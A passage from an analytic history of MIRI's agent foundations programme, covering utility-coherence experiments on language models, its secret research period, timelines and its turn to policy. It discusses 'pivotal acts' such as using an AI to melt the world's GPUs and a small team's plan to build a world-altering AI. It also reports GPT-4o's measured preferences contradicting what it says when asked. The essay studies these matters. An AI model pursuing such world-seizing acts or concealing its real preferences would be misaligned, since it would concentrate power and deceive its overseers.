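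If language models turned out to closely resemble Solomonoff's ideal predictor, that would mostly be a success for his 1964 theory. MIRI's programme began from that theory's shortcomings, and the resemblance is not evidence about the questions Demski and Garrabrant raised, such as how an agent can model a world that it is part of.

### Measuring preferences

The second experiment concerns goals. An ideal agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Having a utility function requires preferences that are *complete* (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and *transitive* (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' preferences have these properties.

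They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and had each model answer "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, so that a model with a habit of answering "A" would come out as indifferent. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

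P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* scores one point above *y* and both have a variance of 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

The formula has to fit all 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes using only a thousand numbers, which is possible only if the preferences are fairly orderly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models grew more capable, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers for a triple are cycles.

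More capable models also came closer to ideal behaviour in other ways. An expected utility maximiser values a gamble at the average utility of its results, weighted by their probabilities, so a 50% chance of $100 should be worth halfway between $100 and nothing. More capable models' utilities for gambles were closer to these averages, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly equalled an average over the possible candidates. Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result. Larger models more consistently valued the starting points as means to the results, but this effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

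This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a trained network is a bundle of habits with nothing in common with an ideal agent, because nobody trained the models to be coherent in this sense. But there are several reasons to be careful with it.

The instructions required an answer of "A" or "B", so a system with no preference between a kayak and a change in interest rates could not say so, and might pick the sentence that sounds more pleasant. Ranking sentences by pleasantness is transitive and requires no goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models improve, and they suspect this is because companies train them on much the same text. They argue that the preferences have too much structure to be mere parroting, but a system that has absorbed a large body of human opinion about what is good and bad would show much of the same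 structure.

The evidence that models act on these preferences is weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. An ideal agent would always choose it. GPT-4o may deny valuing people of one country above those of another when asked directly, but its choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An agent with a single utility function would answer consistently. Simple additional training also raised a small model's agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%, which suggests its preferences were easy to change.

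In at least one respect, larger models moved away from the ideal. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. Ideal agents usually discount the future exponentially, losing the same fraction of value with each month of delay. The larger models discounted hyperbolically, as people do, with value falling steeply at first and slowly later. This can make an agent change its mind for no reason. Suppose it divides the value of money by one plus the number of months it must wait. It will prefer $100 now to $150 next month, which is worth only $75 to it. Offered $100 in 12 months or $150 in 13, it will prefer the $150, since 150/14 is more than 100/13. A year later, when the $100 falls due, it will want to switch. It makes sense that a system trained on human writing would pick up a human inconsistency, and this suggests that models become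 more like people with scale, and resemble ideal agents only where people do.

Transitivity and expected utility are also parts of decision theory that economists had worked out by the 1940s. The experiment did not test how a model reasons about its own copies, a smarter successor or the five-and-ten problem. Like Bloem's evidence, it shows that language models resemble the older ideal theories in some measurable ways, but not that they resemble the agents in MIRI's own theorems. Both papers date from 2025, and the models they studied are well behind current ones.

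### What people saw when they chose a field

In 2017 nobody could have run these tests on a language model worth testing. OpenAI released GPT-2, the first one to attract wide attention, in 2019. People who turned away from ideal agents between 2016 and 2018 were therefore guessing how deep learning would turn out. Their guess may have been reasonable, but they based it on the theory's reputation.

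*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) describes two communities that used different concepts. Machine learning researchers thought of a system's goal as a reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language made little sense to them. Alignment researchers spent years translating their ideas into terms that machine learning researchers would accept. Ngo did this too, and now thinks the work was worth much less than he believed. He recalls Open Philanthropy and other groups pushing hard for it, which he calls a significant mistake. He also reports strong scepticism about agent foundations in the part of AI safety closest to effective altruism, the charitable movement that has supplied much of the field's money. That part of the field also has most of the jobs.

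Ngo thinks the later success of alignment concepts vindicates the people who ignored machine learning fashions. Machine learning researchers now talk about instructions to AI systems and about situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. This supports agent foundations less than it may seem to, because those ideas came from informal arguments about what advanced AI might do, and one can accept all of them without caring about logical induction.

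The opportunities also changed. In *AGI Safety*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Adam Gleave describes a shift from 2016 on, in which many theoretical safety problems became more concrete and leading AI companies started safety teams. A graduate who joined one of these teams in 2017 could run an experiment and know within weeks whether an idea worked, while one who took up logical counterfactuals might have nothing to show after five years.

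The new kind of alignment research also had commercial uses. Christiano went to OpenAI and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they like. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that this work was essential to ChatGPT. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion that had learned only from examples. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples alone. If Ngo is right, prosaic alignment gained researchers partly because it made products better. Agent foundations never had that kind of relevance, but it is no guide to which approach will make AI safe.

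This account fits the field as a whole better than it fits MIRI. MIRI's leaders never accepted that neural networks had made the theory pointless, and they reduced its share of MIRI's research to pursue a different route to AI. Newcomers had no attachment to the theory, and the jobs, the quick results and the doubts of respected people all gave them reasons to work on something else.

The pull toward deep learning continued after 2018. Jan Kulveit, whose research group studies agents composed of other agents, recalled in a reply to Ngo that in early 2023 the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group judged that publishing this would speed up AI, so they wrote nothing about it and continued their theoretical work. Kulveit thinks pursuing the language model ideas might have made the members richer and better known.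 Instead, the group struggled to keep people and find funding.

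## 2018–2020: Confidential research and disputed strategy

Several years before Kulveit's group, MIRI had made a similar choice on a larger scale. On 22 November 2018 Soares announced that the institute would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". The policy mainly covered the engineering-heavy programme that had replaced agent foundations as MIRI's top priority in 2017.

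The explanation that blames MIRI's own choices could be right in two ways. Secrecy may have cut the confidential programme off from critics who could have corrected it. Or the programme may have taken staff and attention from agent foundations, which could have happened even if the programme had been public.

### What MIRI revealed about the new research

Soares described the research only in general terms. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimization. It sought a general method that could produce capable programs, as gradient descent does, but that people could understand and steer from the start. It did not expect its algorithms to match machine learning in speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that they would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a programmer could read directly, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI.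 A third strand used software to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any previously tested in software.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from text to numbers". Haskell's compiler rejects a program whose types do not fit together. In stricter typed languages, a type can state a property that the program must have, and a program that passes the check is a proof that the property holds. The work therefore suited both logicians and programmers. Soares told applicants they would get clear feedback, because their code would either type-check or not. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer, joined MIRI around the time of the announcement.

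The new programme was closer to the old one than its engineering suggests. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor around 2015, and Soares described the old and new programmes as different approaches to the same confusions. He told readers who found logical induction dull that they would probably not like the new work either. The new work appealed to MIRI because good engineers could work on it and because each result suggested what to try next, which had rarely happened under the older agenda. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

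### The case for secrecy

MIRI's main worry was that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes no calculation faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning that can. If a theory of alignable optimization turned out to be like probability theory, publishing it might speed up development of the AI that MIRI feared.

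Soares also thought that publishing made researchers worse at thinking, because people held back from ideas they knew might be dangerous. MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, and researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there. These reports were weak evidence that secrecy worked, because they came from people who already favoured it and described how easily ideas came, not how many were right. Soares also mentioned that many startup founders found it easier to focus when they worked in secret, and that solitary or isolated people had often done early-stage science, but he did not consider better focus a major reason for the policy.

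Finally, Soares argued that explaining half-finished work takes time and helps few people. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes with his intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Readers often misunderstood the purpose of MIRI's papers, and he apologised for this because his own academic papers had poorly explained what he had been confused about.

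MIRI's worry about speeding up AI fits awkwardly with its sense of urgency. Soares wrote that haste was essential, but he also acknowledged that if AGI was close, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people built it, and the value of the research would come mostly from applying it directly to deep learning. In that case, secrecy would protect very little. He answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if they were short. This was a reasonable hedge against long timelines, but it was risky mainly if timelines were short, because a team that went wrong without outside critics would have no time to start again.

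Soares expected confidentiality to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, get less useful criticism, give donors less information for judging its work, and spend effort keeping secrets. Researchers elsewhere would also lose the chance to build on its results. He planned to offset some of the recruiting problem, was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

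### Why the hidden programme failed

In December 2019 MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He said they were stopping partly because progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might come. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected.

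Some of the staff who had worked on the programme left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project, because many of the group, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

Secrecy could have contributed to two of the causes Soares listed, although he did not blame it. Outside critics can often spot a flaw in a theory or tell a team that it is working in the wrong order, even though they cannot make the problem easier. MIRI had given up most of that help. Without a public description of what MIRI tried, the rest of the field also learned very little from the failure, and another group could spend years on the same foundations and run into the same obstacle.

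Publishing the work would not have guaranteed its success. MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda was public from the start, and it shrank within a year. The hidden programme aimed to replace the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI, and most attempts at something that ambitious would fail with or without reviewers. The pandemic does not explain much either. Many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural areas in March 2020, and MIRI reported that living together in quieter places made research and coordination feel faster. It counted the decision to abandon the programme as the biggest change of direction to come out of the new arrangement.

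The evidence that secrecy ruined MIRI's confidential research is thin and will remain so unless MIRI publishes the work. Secrecy made failure more likely and harder to learn from, but nobody outside MIRI can say by how much.

### What agent foundations lost

The new programme drew most of the founders' attention away from agent foundations, though Garrabrant and Demski kept working on it. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the 2014 agenda, were also behind the new directions. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, Garrabrant replaced Soares in forecasting progress in each research area. By then Soares had also handed much of MIRI's management to its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, to free up time for research.

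*Embedded Agency* appeared online in the same weeks as MIRI's new confidentiality policy, and the *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced both, along with several new posts on decision theory and on machines that accept correction. The newsletter's readers would have seen that MIRI was still publishing theory while keeping its engineering work confidential.

That impression was only partly right. In 2020 MIRI wrote that most of the research it ran alongside the hidden programme was also private by default, and that its public work did not represent all its research. Some agent foundations results therefore probably stayed inside MIRI.

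One result that apparently went unpublished concerned trusting a successor. In 2018 Soares mentioned that, while working mainly on the new research, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found the Löbian obstacle. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected himself to "eventually", explaining that he was not putting much time into writing papers. MIRI mentioned the forthcoming paper in its fundraising appeal that winter and called its other recent public results on agent foundations "relatively small". The paper is not among the public work that MIRI listed two years later. If the solution was sound, MIRI had answered one of the central questions of its original agenda and left everyone else to work on it without the answer. This is the clearest case of the confidentiality policy harming agent foundations,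 though the immediate cause was a lack of interest in writing rather than fear that the result could be harmful.

The papers from these years and the posts that MIRI highlighted give a rough minimum count of public work. Only the papers column allows a comparison over time, because the 2018 posts come from just three monthly newsletters and researchers also posted informally in other years.

| Year | Papers | Posts and sequences MIRI highlighted |
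|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3: a proof checker that reasons about itself; reflective oracles; Kosoy's draft on approximation | Not counted |
| 2016 | 4: *Inductive Coherence*; learning with unbounded delays; *Logical Induction*; Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem | Not counted |
| 2017 | 2: functional decision theory; a shorter account of logical induction | Not counted |
| 2018 | 1: a classification of the ways a measure fails once somebody optimises for it | *Embedded Agency* and 8 shorter posts |
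| 2019 | 3: *Embedded Agency* as a paper; Critch's result in its published form; learned optimization | Not counted |
| 2020 | 1: a revised version of Kosoy's work on approximation | Cartesian Frames; Infra-Bayesianism; 4 posts by Demski |

That makes nine papers from 2015 to 2017 and five from 2018 to 2020. The drop is steeper, from eight to two, if one leaves out papers that only restate earlier work. The two later papers with something new were the classification of ways measures fail and the study of learned optimization that Hubinger led. MIRI also became less eager to announce its work. It did not announce Critch's 2019 paper until its December 2020 newsletter, more than four years after he had proved the result.

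The number of papers had already fallen in 2017, a year before MIRI announced its policy. The drop fits both MIRI's decision to start withholding results early that year and a natural lull after *Logical Induction*, which had taken up much of the team's best thinking.

The posts show that theoretical work continued. MIRI announced new write-ups on reflective oracles and cooperation in the spring of 2018, and its list for 2020 is the strongest of the period. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames drops the usual assumption that an agent has fixed inputs and outputs. It describes a situation by a set of ways the agent could be, a set of ways its surroundings could be, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. The same world can then be divided into agent and surroundings in several ways, so one can ask when one agent is part of another. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel, deals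 with a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the truth, as is normal for any reasoner smaller than its world. Roughly, the reasoner uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones and prepares for the worst case within them. Demski wrote that his posts from 2020 reflected a change of perspective in agent foundations.

By 2020 the confidential programme had failed, while the public one was producing new frameworks. This counts against the claim that secrecy stifled the theory altogether. But the work had moved from papers to long sequences of forum posts, which are harder for academics to find, cite or referee. Soares had encouraged this. He told researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, and he complained that no AI journal or conference wanted a paper whose only point was that its authors were less confused than before. Open Philanthropy had already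 faulted the field for its limited contact with universities, and the move to forum posts made it even harder to recruit from them.

### Colleagues, recruits and donors

The effect on the people around MIRI is harder to document, because the policy limited what they knew. Jessica Taylor, who left in 2017, has described some of MIRI's internal discussions in comments on a 2025 essay by Wei Dai. The researchers discussed "pivotal acts", large interventions that would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, such as using an aligned AI to melt all the world's graphics processors. She once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, and others told her the act had to be much bigger. She could not say how much of this MIRI meant to do itself, and she said its confidentiality made it difficult to know how much influence the institute thought it had.

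Wei Dai also recalls that, some time after 2016, Taylor told him MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. He thinks she wanted him to speak out against it. His account is second-hand, and Taylor had left MIRI before Soares announced the programme, so it is better evidence of MIRI's intentions than of the daily effects of secrecy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave perhaps the most telling account of MIRI's isolation, though he did not mean it as criticism. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, yet he said he understood the four or five confidential years much less well than the rest. That contact made him better placed than almost anyone to notice any mistakes the institute was making.

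In his announcement, Soares defended the policy for MIRI. He knew that people would find it disappointing, but thought that researchers gained more from thinking freely than they lost, and he offered other ways to get involved. Programmers could attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that taught reasoning skills, or get help through a retraining programme. Mathematicians interested in agent foundations could apply to the summer programmes, which had taken six interns and thirty fellows in 2018. These options let recruits meet the researchers but could not show them much of the main research before they joined.

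MIRI fell behind on hiring. By late November 2018 it had added two of the ten research staff it wanted by the end of 2019. It had kept its new work private since 2017, which may have made hiring harder, but it also wanted people with unusual abilities and a taste for its way of thinking, and it required them to live in Berkeley for its favoured projects.

Donations are even weaker evidence that secrecy hurt MIRI, because secrecy did not leave it short of money. MIRI (2018) opened its fundraiser four days after the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 people, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. It had far exceeded its final target a year earlier, but a cryptocurrency boom had helped then, and prices had collapsed by late 2018. The 2018 total was also about 50% more than MIRI raised in its record summer fundraiser of 2015, when it published nearly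 everything. Open Philanthropy later increased its support.

### Wei Dai's criticism

Wei Dai thinks the trouble started long before 2017. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was to have a small team build a world-altering friendly AI, and that people had enough arguments at the time to see the plan was bad. He first wrote "take over the world", and changed it after discussion with Habryka and Taylor. He had five objections:

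- MIRI would have built its own answer to metaethics (the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true) into the machine, though most philosophers did not accept that answer.
- A small team could not find every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never have dared to switch the machine on, which made the plan pointless, and if it switched the machine on anyway it was reckless.
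- Success would have put enormous power in the hands of a few people.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to this if anyone had asked.
- The plan encouraged others to race, and made it harder for people who wanted to slow AI down to get a hearing.

He suggested that MIRI should have worked on making people smarter, for example through embryo selection, while trying to delay AI. He had been urging the institute to consider such alternatives since 2004.

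There is good evidence that the plan existed in the early years. The institute's original mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build one. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the friendly AI. That year MIRI changed its mission statement to say that it would build such a machine only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary.

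The later evidence is less clear. Yudkowsky described a more limited goal in 2015, an AI that carries out a specific task instead of governing the future, and Eli Tyre, another commenter, remembered a deliberate switch to that goal around 2016. MIRI's 2017 fundraising post proposed a "minimal aligned AGI" that a suitable project, not necessarily MIRI, might build. Much of this chronology comes from a report that an AI search tool compiled for Wei Dai. He thought the report seemed good, but it dates the change to June 2015 based on little more than the creation date of a web page.

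### Replies to Wei Dai

Habryka objected to the claim that MIRI planned to do all this itself. He said that in the years he knew it, MIRI tried to make technical progress, build a public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He saw an enormous difference between planning to use a powerful AI to stop all the others and advising whoever builds one first to do so. Wei Dai replied that he was mainly criticizing the plan from more than twelve years before, and that different people at MIRI probably had different intentions, with Yudkowsky both the most eager to build something and the most influential.

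Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, agreed that the plan was bad but argued that its supporters had always known this and thought everything else was worse. More geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as well as safety research, since most living geniuses do not work on safety. Any other group that built the machine would also have untested ethics, hidden flaws and excessive power. Byrnes also distinguished trying to build a friendly AI from warning the world about AI. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes counted both as part of publicising the subject. DeepMind took a very different technical route, and he doubted that its founders ever saw MIRI as a competitor.

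Wei Dai's argument about hidden flaws is harder to answer. He pointed out that cryptographers have published security proofs, let the research community check them for years, and then found that an assumption about what an attacker could do was wrong. A small secret team would have a harder problem and fewer people to check its work. Another commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably secure, and that it might be right to use a solution if it somehow stood up to thorough scrutiny. But Wei Dai thought thousands of researchers would have to examine such a design over years or decades, which MIRI could not allow while it valued speed and confidentiality.

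However, the criticism doesn't fit the timing of the decline well. MIRI had the plan, or something close to it, throughout the years when agent foundations did best. The plan was also a reason to do the theory, since people who intend to build a mind from first principles need to know those principles. Even if the strategy was wrong from the start, it helped agent foundations during those years.

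MIRI's expectation of a sudden leap in AI ability may have harmed agent foundations through the confidential research programme. Taylor recalled that MIRI expected the leap to come once someone found the right ideas. A group with those ideas could then build an AGI far less efficient than the best possible one and still be ahead. This assumption helps explain why MIRI thought it worth developing an alternative to gradient descent that could not compete with it on speed or cost. If progress is gradual instead, a slower and safer method has to compete with systems that improve every year. MIRI therefore took the founders of agent foundations away from it for a project whose usefulness depended on a disputed forecast. That decision is more likely to have been a strategic error than the secrecy was, and MIRI could have made it just as easily while publishing everything.

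Ngo defended MIRI by arguing that its plan failed gracefully, since it began with understanding agents rather than spending money and computing power on systems nobody understood. Habryka cited an old prediction by Carl Shulman that a small, cautious team would drop a design it could not show to be safe, and thought MIRI had done roughly this in 2020. That comparison gives MIRI a little too much credit, because Soares gave up the programme for moving too slowly, and it never got far enough to test whether the team would refuse to switch on a working machine.

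## 2020–2024: Short timelines and the end of the MIRI team

Soares gave up on the confidential programme in December 2020. His reason, as MIRI quoted it, was that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and those making slow progress would do better to switch to something that might shape the first AGI systems. This reasoning could have applied to any slow research, and within four years MIRI's leaders had applied it to agent foundations, which was also slow.

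The argument depends on estimates of how soon AGI will arrive and how long the theory will take. MIRI published far more about the first than the second.

### MIRI's forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the forecast that people in AI safety argued about most. She estimated when developers could afford the computation needed for transformative AI, judging the amount by comparison with the human brain and other biology. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected her method and thought her dates too late. He gave no forecast, but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

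Yudkowsky now looks closer than Cotra on the date of transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of Cotra's assumptions have held up better than those of her critics, but a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

MIRI's public statements from 2021 show its pessimism more clearly than its timelines. Late that year Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had estimated at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, which Soares called much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Someone who expected AGI in 40 years could have made the same remarks. MIRI later explained that by "soon" in those years it had meant that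 AGI might be only a few years away and that a wait of 30 years or more no longer seemed likely.

In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, using the definition in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their median forecast was nine years, or about 2032. Most said less than ten years, but one said 52, which raised the mean considerably, to 14.6 years. MIRI (2024) reported the poll in a footnote to its January strategy update.

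The poll recorded what the researchers believed, but MIRI had already begun to change its strategy. Yudkowsky started a new round of public appearances early in 2023, and in October MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. MIRI also said that its timelines had been short before ChatGPT came out. The team had therefore continued through at least two years of short timelines, so something else must have changed in 2023.

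### The turn to policy

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that engineers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

The public reaction was a bigger surprise. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That winter Malo Bourgon, who had just succeeded Soares as MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

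Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024 put policy first among MIRI's three objectives, above all an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communication came second, mainly to support the policy work, and research came third. MIRI chose this order because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. It still thought policy very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed worse. In the comments, a staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

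In the update, MIRI said it would continue its alignment programmes and expand its research team, but it was more pessimistic about whether the work would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy provided more time.

Lisa Thiergart's dissent in the same update carries extra weight because she managed MIRI's research. She agreed that policy and communication work could help in the short term, but preferred research in the longer term. She wanted technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and thought such arguments were scarcer than philosophical ones for the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building an academic consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

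Thiergart wanted more experimental researchers, and she mentioned the theorists' experience only as one thing to draw on for safety standards. MIRI took up part of her proposal. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a technical governance team of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, which MIRI hoped to expand to five to eight people by the end of the year. MIRI was therefore hiring researchers again while it was deciding what to do with its theorists. Barnett had just written a report with Jeremy Gillen, another MIRI researcher, arguing that catastrophe is the default result of training powerful AI without fundamental advances.

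### How the team ended

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. MIRI explained that rapid progress in AI had made the two men increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and that they had moved on to other priorities. MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work".

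MIRI's leaders had considered having the team work on different questions, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would accept donations on the group's behalf and the group would spend only that money. MIRI had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, another research group. The newsletter did not explain why parting ways seemed better.

Short timelines explain why Soares and Yudkowsky would not spend MIRI's time and money on the team. They are a weaker explanation for why MIRI would not host it at other people's expense, especially when MIRI had reserves for about two years of spending. The most likely reason is that hosting a group takes attention even when someone else pays, and that the group would have fit poorly in an organisation whose leaders no longer believed in its work.

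Demski's account supports this. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he wrote that the decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. The discussions must therefore have started before or within months of the update that promised to continue alignment research. He also wrote that at MIRI there was always an idea that "if we came up with something sufficiently good, something would happen", but it was unclear to him what would happen.

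An employee answering donors' questions for MIRI (2025) said that, in their personal opinion, the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" because it did a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that projects at MIRI only have a chance when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owns them. By 2024, the two people who had sponsored agent foundations no longer wanted that role.

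MIRI's standard for support also seems to have changed. After 2020, its staff said MIRI would make sure that any alignment idea with even a tiny scrap of hope had funding. Agent foundations met that standard in 2022 but lost its place at MIRI in 2024.

### The argument from deadlines

In December 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The crude model of researcher-years and years until AGI assumed a fixed arrival date. A better model, whose numbers are all invented, treats the date as uncertain.

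Suppose that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in every year, and that the average wait is *m* years. Suppose the theory needs exactly *n* more years of work. The chance that AGI arrives on any given day is then one divided by the number of days in *m* years. The theorists finish in time only if AGI fails to arrive on every day of their *n* years, and multiplying the daily chances together gives, very nearly,

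P(theory finished in time) = e^(−*n*/*m*).

| Years of work the theory needs | Average wait of 30 years | Average wait of 13 years | Average wait of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

The middle column roughly matches MIRI's poll, since a median wait of nine years in this model means an average wait of about 13. When the average wait falls from 30 years to five, a three-year project's chance of finishing in time falls by about two-fifths, a ten-year project's by about four-fifths, and a 30-year project's by a factor of almost 150.

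The timelines explanation depends on the intractability explanation, because short timelines are a strong reason to stop research only if people already believe it will be slow. Anyone who thought the theory was three years from completion would have had little reason to close the team, even if they expected AGI in five years.

MIRI never published its own estimate of *n*. The nearest thing is a staff member's comment on the January update, in which they said policymakers could easily verify that the alignment problem was unsolved, but it would be much harder to show them that a solution was "very likely generations away". If two generations is about 50 years, the theory would have had less than a one in five chance of being finished in time, even with an average wait of 30 years for advanced AI.

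The model can also show how much each belief contributed. A hypothetical researcher in 2014 expects AGI in 30 years on average and thinks the theory needs 15 years, which gives a 61% chance of finishing in time. By 2024 the same researcher expects AGI in 13 years and thinks the theory needs 50, and the chance is 2%. It would have been 32% if only the AGI forecast had changed, and 19% if only the estimate of the work had changed. With these numbers, losing faith in the research lowers the chance more than shorter timelines do, but neither alone brings it down to 2%.

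The theory would also have to be finished before AGI arrives, so that people have time to use it. If AI companies needed five years to build on it, every figure in the middle column would fall by about a third. Demski was unsure what would happen after a good result, which suggests that MIRI had no firm plan for that stage.

### Sudden insights

A commenter on the January update objected to the assumption that theory proceeds on a schedule, pointing out that physicists committed to absolute rest spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein published special relativity. Someone close to such an insight, the commenter said, often seems to outsiders to be doing something weird in a corner. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment within 10 years, perhaps much sooner, and that MIRI's failure so far was weak evidence against this because only 10 to 20 people had tried original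 lines of attack, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

This changes the calculation. Suppose the breakthrough, like AGI, has the same chance of arriving each year, with an average wait of *n* years. The yearly chances are then 1/*n* for the breakthrough and 1/*m* for AGI, so the probability that the breakthrough comes first is

(1/*n*) / (1/*n* + 1/*m*) = *m*/(*m* + *n*).

If the work takes 30 years on average and AGI arrives in five years on average, the chance of finishing first is about 14%, compared with 0.25% under the fixed schedule. Shorter timelines still hurt, but much less.

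The programme's history partly supports the commenter. Logical induction was a leap of this kind, but there has been no such leap on logical counterfactuals. A leap that produced another ideal theory with no practical method would also leave much of the work undone.

Another commenter, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it had once been too sure that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably too sure that alignment was extremely hard. A MIRI staff member replied that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had the least hope, were also the team's sponsors.

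### What a pause would change

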